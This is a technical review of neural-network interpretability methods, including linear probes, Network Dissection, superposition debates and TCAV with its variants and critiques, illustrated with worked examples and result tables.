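Whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the data processing inequality implies that no layer can contain more of that information than the pixels do. Yet probes on later layers make far fewer errors than probes on earlier ones.

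The four points that a linear probe could not separate at the start of this report show how this is possible. One class lies at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the next layer computes s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Input | Class | s | u | s − 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

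A linear probe on s and u now separates the classes perfectly. The layer has also lost information about the input, because it maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same activations. If the four inputs are equally likely, information about the input drops from 2 bits to 1.5, while information about the class stays at 1 bit.

Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in them. A linear probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier, not how much information there is. This distinction later became central to criticism of probing.

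### From classes to concepts

A probe for the class "lion" can show at which layer lions become easy to recognise, but not whether that layer represents fur, grass or the colour yellow. Alain and Bengio noted that researchers could train the same probes on other labels. Probing for such features would require images in which people have labelled them.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled a dataset of this kind, Broden, from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

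Network Dissection doesn't train a probe. It treats each unit, meaning one filter with its grid of responses, as a ready-made detector and searches for the concept that fits it best. For unit k, the researchers choose a threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the labelled picture and mark the area above the threshold. The match between this marked area M and the area L labelled with concept c is the intersection divided by the union, with both summed over the images:

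IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

Suppose there are two pictures of dogs. In one, the unit marks 8 pixels and the dog covers 20, with 6 pixels in both, so the union is 8 + 20 − 6 = 22. In the other, the unit marks 4 pixels, the dog covers 10, and they don't overlap, so the union is 14. The score is (6 + 0)/(22 + 14), or about 0.17.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04. Scores tend to be low because the marked area is always small. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit whose marks all fall on it scores only 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the marked area must lie on the concept, compared with 5% for marks placed at random. More than half of a detector's strongest responses can therefore fall on something else. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

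### Detectors by layer and network

The researchers checked the labels on AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on photographs of 205 kinds of scene. People described what each unit responded to, and other people judged whether the descriptions were right. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the units with confirmed descriptions by type. The last column shows how often people accepted the label Network Dissection had chosen for these units.

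| Layer | Units | Confirmed | Colour or texture | Material or part | Object | Scene | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 15 | 109 | 15 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 26 | 127 | 14 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 24 | 114 | 21 | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last. The automatic labels are much less reliable than the human descriptions, which people accepted 76% to 91% of the time. One reason is that the method can only choose concepts that are in Broden. It chose "crosswalk" for one unit that a person described as "horizontal lines".

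Zhou and colleagues then counted the different concepts that had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects.

The ranking partly reflects size. Widening the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors, with about the same accuracy. VGG had the most detectors relative to its number of units. The task a network learns also matters. A network that had learned to add colour to grey pictures received no colour in its input and had almost no colour detectors.

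### Rotating the activations

If concepts lay along most directions in a layer's activation space, any single unit or random mixture of units would look meaningful. An earlier study had reported this. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 activations h of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with r = Qh, where Q is a random rotation that mixes all the units. With only two units, one for dogs (d) and one for cars (c), a 45-degree rotation would give (d + c)/√2 and (c − d)/√2, and neither new unit would be specific to dogs or cars.

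Rotating the activations h by a matrix Q loses no information. For any linear probe with weights w, a probe with weights Qw gives the same output on the rotated activations, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. But the rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. When the rotation was applied in smaller amounts, the number fell gradually as the amount increased.

The rest of the network didn't depend on this alignment either. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet, which reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on the originals. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also greatly reduced the number of detectors and slightly raised accuracy.

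The units therefore align with Broden's concepts much better than random directions do. The ReLU may contribute to this, because it acts on each unit separately and so treats the units' axes differently from other directions. But the experiment does not show whether a direction chosen for a particular concept would fit that concept better than any single unit.

### Single filters and learned combinations

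Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single filter for each concept with a learned combination of all the filters in a layer. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To decide whether a pixel belongs to a concept, the combination computes

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K,

where m_k is 1 if filter k exceeds its threshold at that position and 0 if it doesn't. The pixel counts as part of the concept if the sum is positive. In a second task, a logistic regression used each filter's average activation to predict whether the concept occurred anywhere in the image. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on new images.

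| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's area | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detecting it in the image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

The combination of filters has an advantage over a single filter because it can always copy one by giving all the others a weight of zero. When it did worse, the cause was usually too little training data. Of the 133 concepts on which it failed in the detection task at layer 5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

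Most concepts involve several filters, but far from all of them. Fong and Vedaldi tested how many were needed by keeping only the filters with the largest weights and retraining the combination. At layer 5, which has 256 filters, marking where a concept appears in an image worked best with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the detection task, accuracy stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other types of concept.

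Individual filters still matter when they are combined. For 82% of concepts at layer 5, filters that were better at marking the concept on their own also tended to receive larger weights in the combination.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that the same filter was often the best match for several concepts. Filter 66 at layer 5, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15% of the filters in layer 1 were the best match for at least 20 concepts each in the area task. Some sharing was unavoidable because the test assigned a best filter to each of 682 concepts and layer 1 had only 64 filters, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter.

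The learned weights form a vector for each concept, and similar concepts often have similar vectors. In the area task, the closest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. The closest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", but their similarity was only 0.17, so this analogy is weak. Concept activation vectors, which researchers developed to test how a concept affects a classification, are also directions across a whole layer.

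### Units or directions

Researchers disagree about whether networks represent concepts with single units or with directions across many units. The dispute combines two claims, that each concept has its own unit and that each unit has one meaning. The second can be true when the first is false. If a layer had separate units for spaniels, poodles and terriers, each unit would have one meaning, but detecting dogs in general would require combining several units.

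The rotation experiment is the main early evidence in favour of units. One argument for directions is that a network probably needs to distinguish many more concepts than it has filters in a layer. Another is that some units respond to apparently unrelated things, which researchers call being polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a unit in Inception v1 (GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) found in *HINT* that "bird" and "car" shared units in a VGG network, and that a linear classifier for birds also responded to car wheels.

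One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them directions that interfere only a little. For example, two units could store three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the value along its direction is 1 and the value along each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two are present, the value along each of their directions is only 0.5, so the arrangement works best if concepts rarely occur together. However, a polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition, since the two rotated dog and car units above are both polysemantic even though they store only two concepts.

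In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged both the evidence and the explanation. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the case for superposition in Inception v1. The essay attributes that network's confusing later layers to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. In a version with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, adds that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. It also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

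The redesigned network shows that an image classifier need not have polysemantic units. It doesn't show that each unit in the original networks responded to only one concept, though Cammarata argues that even the least selective units responded mostly to related concepts.

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are transformers whose neurons produce one number per token instead of a grid of numbers over an image. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role and another 7% or so have two related roles. These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as a single role.

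In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output, not only what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the prompt is about either of two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

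These results support the claim that a neuron usually has one meaning, but not the claim that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

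## Testing whether a visual concept affects a classification

An image classifier's activations may contain clear information about stripes even if stripes don't affect its answer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to check whether a concept affects the classification. They trained a linear probe for the concept, then calculated whether a class's score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the probe's direction. Users define a concept by supplying example images, so it doesn't have to be one of the classifier's categories.

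### From example images to a score

To test whether stripes affect the classification of zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and save the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.
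5. For each of many zebra images, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in that direction.

The direction in step 4 is the concept activation vector, or CAV. It is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h_k the part of the network that turns them into a score for class k, and v the CAV. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

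S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h_k(f(x) + εv) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h_k(f(x)) contains the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images).

Suppose a layer has two activations. The CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the zebra score for one zebra image is (0.8, −0.2). The sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is positive, so a small step in the direction of the CAV raises the zebra score. If 70 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.7.

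### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with different random images, and compute a TCAV score for each run. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent effect. For zebras, the test ruled out a misleadingly high score for "dotted" at one layer.

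With 500 runs, even a small effect can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is clearly significant. The test also uses the same concept images in every run, so it can't detect whether they were poorly chosen.

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To distinguish such concepts, Kim and colleagues also train relative CAVs, which compare one concept with others instead of with random images. A relative CAV for stripes might come from a classifier that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. A high TCAV score then means the class score rises as the activations become more striped and less dotted or meshed. This rise could reflect a positive effect of stripes, a negative effect of the other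 textures, or both.

### What the derivative adds to a probe

A probe's accuracy depends only on the activations, while the derivative also depends on the layers above them. In the example, a concept with the CAV (0.24, 0.97) would have a sensitivity of almost zero, because this direction is at right angles to the gradient. A probe might still detect that concept with 100% accuracy. The derivative can therefore show whether the class score is sensitive to a concept that a probe can detect.

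The derivative used in TCAV measures only the effect of a tiny change to the current activations. Suppose the zebra score is min(s, 1), where s is the amount of stripes, so the score rises until s = 1 and then stays level. For zebra images with s = 3, the derivative is zero and the TCAV score is 0, although the class score would fall if the stripes disappeared. A test that removes the concept from the activations can therefore give a different result.

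The TCAV score also ignores the size of each sensitivity. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 on every image scores 1.0, while one with a sensitivity of 5 on 60 images and −0.001 on the other 40 scores 0.6. Kim and colleagues counted signs because the result is easy to interpret, and noted that a different measure could account for size.

At the last layer before a linear output, the gradient is the class's row of weights, which is the same for every image. Each CAV therefore gives a TCAV score of either 0 or 1. An average of 0.7 over many runs means that 70% of the CAVs pointed in a direction that raises the class score, not that the concept helps with 70% of the images.

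### Stripes, dumbbells and biased training data

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched the intended concepts. They made a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches showed pinstripes, like those on business suits. This fits the concept, but also shows that a CAV can pick up whatever its example images have in common.

They then tested two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Red was important for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and one racial group to ping-pong balls, although neither gender nor race was a category in the classifiers' training. The effect of the racial concept grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while stripes already affected the zebra score in earlier layers.

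For dumbbells, the researchers collected just 30 images per concept from a search engine. They found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tested. Earlier researchers had generated a picture to trigger a network's dumbbell response, and it showed an arm holding the weight. TCAV supported that observation numerically without a large labelled dataset.

The linear classifiers' accuracy also roughly indicates where in the network each concept becomes readable. Accuracy was high for colours at every layer and increased towards the output for objects and people. This agrees with the detectors that Network Dissection found, except that a linear classifier can still detect colour in layers where few single units respond to it.

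### Captions with a known effect

These results are plausible, but nobody knows exactly which concepts a standard classifier uses. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test for which the correct answer was approximately known. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the dataset, every caption was correct. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words, which made the captions a less useful clue to what the picture showed. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions in its training data.

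The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object itself, and if accuracy dropped, the network had probably relied on the caption. They made one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. This agreement between accuracy and TCAV scores is encouraging, although the test covers only a few simple classes. A network that is accurate without captions may also still use the caption when there is one.

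The researchers used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Fifty people each completed six tasks in which they looked at four images with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against relying on those maps alone, but it doesn't show that people interpret TCAV scores better, because the participants never saw any.

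### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 4, the concepts doctors use to diagnose that stage had high TCAV scores, and an unrelated concept had a low score.

For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a more advanced stage also had a fairly high score. This may explain why the network often misgraded these mild cases as grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The researchers did not test whether doing so would correct the grades. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing images of tissue, found that TCAV was still largely a research tool in that field.

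### Why more images may not make the score stable

Two TCAV analyses of the same network and concept can give scores of 0.7 and 0.5 just because they used different random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Using ten times as many images therefore reduces the variance to about a tenth. The two researchers confirmed the 1/N relationship on image, text and tabular data.

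However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, its estimate is positive about half the time, no matter how precise the CAV becomes. Each change of sign switches that image's contribution to the score between 0 and 1. Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of images each. To get a stable direction, they recommend a single run with as many images as possible.

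In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. They divide each sensitivity by its standard error to get t, then average Φ(t) over the images, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They interpret Φ(t) as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. An image with t = 0.1 contributes 0.54, and one with t = 3 contributes 0.999. With a less steep version of Φ, a single CAV gives the same average score as several runs, with about a third less variance under their assumptions.

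This helps, but the score still doesn't measure effect size. With enough images, the standard error is so small that even a negligible positive sensitivity contributes almost 1. Scores for neutral concepts also still vary. When the true sensitivity is zero, Φ(t) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a yes-or-no count.

### Different answers from different layers

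In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues detected stripes with at least 96% accuracy in every ResNet-50 layer they tested. But the TCAV scores suggested that stripes raised the model's scores for tigers and leopards at one late layer and had no clear effect at earlier ones. A researcher who tested only one layer could have drawn either conclusion.

Nicolson and colleagues explain why CAVs from two layers are unlikely to be equivalent. Let F be the function that turns the activations a of the earlier layer into those of the later one. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ have the same effect if

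F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂

for every image. This holds if F is linear, but networks place non-linear functions between layers. With the ReLU, for example, a step from 2 to 3 changes the output by 1, while a step from −3 to −2 changes it by 0. No single v₂ can match both. The researchers proved that, apart from linear functions, the condition holds only if F adds a pattern that repeats exactly at intervals of v₁, which is improbable.

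Different directions may still produce similar scores, so they also measured how often layers agreed on whether a concept raised or lowered a class score. The measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.868 for ResNet-50 and 0.841 for networks trained on Elements, their own dataset of simple coloured shapes. Even splits were rare, but 14% of the ResNet-50 results and 23% of the Elements results were at or below 0.5, the value when one layer in four disagrees with the rest. They recommend testing several layers.

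### Concepts that occur together

A CAV is named after the images that produced it, but it may also represent other things. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of Elements. In one, colours and shapes occurred in all combinations, while in the other, only triangles were red. They trained a network on each version and tested the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour.

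In the network trained on all combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the other network, "red" did too. That network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be using colour. They attributed the high score to the overlap between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

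Perfect accuracy proves only that the network does not need red to recognise a striped triangle. Red reliably indicated a triangle in the training images, so the network could also have learned to raise the class score when it detected red. The TCAV score can't distinguish these explanations. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a problem that CAVs share with ordinary probes, because a concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts.

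CAVs for colours that exclude each other often pointed in partly opposite directions. The CAV for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green".

### Position in the image

At a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate weight for every filter at every position in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues measured the size of these weights across the grid. When the example images showed red objects only on the left, the CAV had large weights on the left and almost none on the right, so it represented "red on the left" rather than red in general.

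If the examples always show a concept in the same place, its CAV can depend on that position, which can distort a result but can also be useful. The researchers trained a network to recognise striped triangles only on the left side of an image. CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for those on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. Researchers can compare left and right CAVs in this way to test whether a classifier's response to a concept depends on position.

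### Plausible scores from unreliable directions

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The concepts included irregular blood vessels and other signs that doctors look for, and each was represented by 70 images. The linear classifiers distinguished concept images from random images with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Replacing the random images with images that lacked the relevant structure raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

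The TCAV scores for many of these concepts agreed across layers, and the irregular structures had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But the new CAVs for opposite concepts were often closer to each other than to the CAVs for any other concept. The CAV for regular blood vessels, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular blood vessels and zero or negative similarity with all the others. Both classifiers had learned from the same negative examples, which were images without such vessels, so both CAVs may have represented the presence of vessels instead of their shape.

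Nicolson and colleagues therefore decided that they could not interpret the scores for the medical concepts, even though the scores were plausible. They also tested whether the network responded to rulers, which appear in some of the photographs. Results from one layer suggested that a ruler raised the melanoma score, while results from another suggested that a ruler lowered it, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

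### When the best classifier points the wrong way

Even with well-chosen images, a classifier's weights can point away from the concept, because classifiers also use activations unrelated to the concept if these help to cancel out noise. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that training a classifier to separate two groups is different from finding how a concept changes the activations.

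Suppose stripes add 2 to a network's first activation and leave the second unchanged, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). In each image, lighting also adds the same random amount to both activations. A classifier can remove the effect of lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, which perfectly separates striped images from unstriped ones. The classifier's concept activation vector (CAV) is then (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71).

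If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.6, 0.8) for every zebra image, the sensitivity in the concept's direction is 0.6. The sensitivity in the direction of the probe's CAV is 0.71 × 0.6 − 0.71 × 0.8, or about −0.14. The TCAV score is therefore 0 when it should be 1, even though the probe is perfectly accurate.

Pahde and colleagues propose pattern CAVs, which use the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

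v = mean(with the concept) − mean(without the concept).

In the example, the average effect of lighting is the same in both groups, so it cancels and leaves the correct direction.

To test this on image classifiers, they inserted artificial concepts into images and measured how the activations changed. Pattern CAVs matched these changes better than classifier CAVs did at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, although classifier CAVs were better at separating the two groups. The comparison somewhat favours pattern CAVs, because it defines the correct direction as a difference in activations, which pattern CAVs estimate directly. But this is also a reasonable definition of the concept's effect on the activations.

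They also used synthetic pictures of birds in which one part, such as the beak or wings, determined the class and the other parts varied at random. A network had to use the relevant part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave the greatest possible distance from 0.5, but classifier CAVs did not. On ResNet18, all methods reached that distance. This measure is the same whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a CAV that pointed in exactly the wrong direction would also do well.

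Better directions can help correct a network. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to some melanoma images, which encouraged ResNet18 to use them as a shortcut. They then trained it further, penalizing its sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. When every test image had a timestamp, accuracy was 54% without the penalty, 59% with a classifier CAV and 73% with a pattern CAV. On images without timestamps, however, the pattern CAV reduced accuracy from 84% to 76%. The researchers still recommend classifier CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present, because the goal there is to separate the groups.

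*E-TCAV* (2026) found that the choice of classifier explains some of the variation in TCAV scores. Signal CAV, a different way of calculating the concept's direction, made the scores more consistent across layers in the final block of a network.

### FastCAV

Training hundreds of classifiers is slow when a layer has hundreds of thousands of activations. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replaced the training with averages. FastCAV takes the direction from the average activations of all the images to the average activations of the concept images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that this is the same direction as a pattern CAV. If half the images are concept images, FastCAV's vector is exactly half as long as the pattern CAV before scaling.

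Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier fitted to leave the widest possible gap between two groups. They used 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time, and repeated each comparison with 30 sets of random images. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between CAVs from different runs.

| Network | Seconds per CAV, FastCAV | Seconds per CAV, SVM | Accuracy, FastCAV | Accuracy, SVM | Similarity, FastCAV | Similarity, SVM |
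|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.4 | 44.7 | 95% | 93% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 135.4 | 89% | 87% | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 5.5 | 269.6 | 90% | 93% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 | 50.5 | 82% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 6.1 | 301.6 | 89% | 88% | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The FastCAV paper reports that FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster, although the average times for Inception v3 and ResNet-50 imply a ratio above 100. Accuracy was about the same. FastCAV's directions varied much less between runs, partly because only the random images changed and the average of the concept images stayed the same. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how stable the directions are when the concept images change.

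FastCAV and SVM directions were also fairly similar to each other, with average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90 for these networks, which seems to conflict with Pahde and colleagues' warning. One likely reason for the similarity is that 120 images are far too few to estimate how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together, so the SVM has limited ability to cancel out unrelated variation. The directions still differ by about 26 to 36 degrees, which can change the sign of a small sensitivity.

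The researchers recommend at least 60 images per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells. They also used FastCAV to track textures as a ResNet-50 trained, with 100 random sets after every pass through the data. During training, "wave" was the easiest texture to detect in the first of the network's four blocks but ranked 32nd in the last. "Lined" stayed near the top throughout.

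### Manipulation through the random images

If a CAV points away from the average of the random images, anyone who chooses those images can influence it. Schnoor and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They chose whether the sensitivities for each of three classes should be mostly positive or mostly negative, then searched for the CAV that came closest to that pattern. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, choosing different patterns visibly shifted the sensitivities.

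The attack changes activations inside the network, so it doesn't prove that someone could find ordinary photographs with the same effect. The researchers present it as a worst case and do not report a success rate. But averaging over many runs doesn't protect the score if all the random images come from the same biased collection, so a published TCAV score is hard to evaluate without knowing how its random images were chosen.

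### Directions from the boundary between concepts

Pattern CAVs use the average of each group, but *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses only the examples where two groups come closest. For two concepts, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 2, the method finds pairs of nearby activations from opposite groups. It calculates the direction from one member of each pair to the other, then searches for the single vector most similar to all these directions.

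Walker tested the method on a small digit classifier and measured the average directional derivative, which reflects size as well as sign. For nearly all pairs of digits, the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more than an ordinary relative CAV did. It also lowered the original digit's score more. Changing the classifier's output from 0 to 2 took a smaller step along the boundary vector than along the relative CAV. However, the search for pairs is slow, because its running time grows with the square of the number of examples. In a vision transformer, later layers also had fewer pairs for calculating the vector.

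In both networks, the concepts were the classifier's own classes, so the results don't show whether boundary vectors would represent stripes or blood vessels better. A larger effect on the class score isn't enough to show that they would, because the direction with the largest possible effect is always the gradient, which doesn't depend on any concept images.

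## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe and its data

Probes scored well on several sentence tasks even when the encoder had random weights, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect anything the encoder learned. A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples and may learn much of the task from them. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several ways to measure the probe's own contribution, but disagreed about whether to subtract it.

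### Untrained networks and the amount of probe data

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs trained on four tasks, including translation and language modelling, with an LSTM of the same design that had random weights. A probe with one hidden layer used the LSTM's hidden state for each word to predict either the word's part of speech, from 45 options, or its finer grammatical category, from 1,327. The finer categories describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, a transitive verb is in the category of words that take a noun phrase on each side.

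The probes were trained on all of the roughly 40,000 labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them. The table gives accuracy at the first layer, in per cent. The baseline assigns each word its most common label in the probe's training data.

| Task and share of probe data | Baseline | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model | Gap between the LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
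| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Grammatical category, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| Grammatical category, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Grammatical category, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

Training the LSTM seems to add only three points to part-of-speech accuracy when the probe is trained on all its data, but twenty when the probe is trained on 1% of it, although the LSTM's activations are the same in both cases. The amount of probe data can also reverse a ranking. LSTMs trained to reproduce 63 million sentences scored lower than the untrained LSTM with all the probe data (about 92%), but higher than it with 1% (about 80%).

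Probes do this well on random activations because the activations still identify words. Each word starts with its own random vector, and random weights mix the vectors of nearby words but keep different inputs distinct. A probe on the untrained word vectors scored 90.2% on parts of speech, almost exactly the baseline, so it had in effect learned which tag goes with each word. A probe on the hidden state can also recognise neighbouring words and memorise which combinations go with which label. This helps less with only 400 training sentences, because most combinations in the test set are new.

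Zhang and Bowman tested whether probes tag words only by recognising their neighbours. They trained probes to name a word a few positions away, out of about 1,000 candidates, and the untrained LSTM did better than every trained one. If tagging depended only on this ability, the untrained LSTM should also have been the best at tagging, but it wasn't. The trained LSTMs must therefore hold grammatical information that a probe can generalise from, though the test doesn't measure how much of their 96.7% tagging accuracy comes from it.

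### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. For parts of speech, their control task works as follows:

1. Draw a random label for every distinct word, using each label about as often as the real data do.
2. Give that label to the word wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences is an adverb.
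3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels do not depend on grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. It can do no better than chance on words that did not occur in training.

Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical links by predicting which word each word depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that always links it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which compares two word vectors through a learned matrix. The table gives results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo.

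| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Links | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
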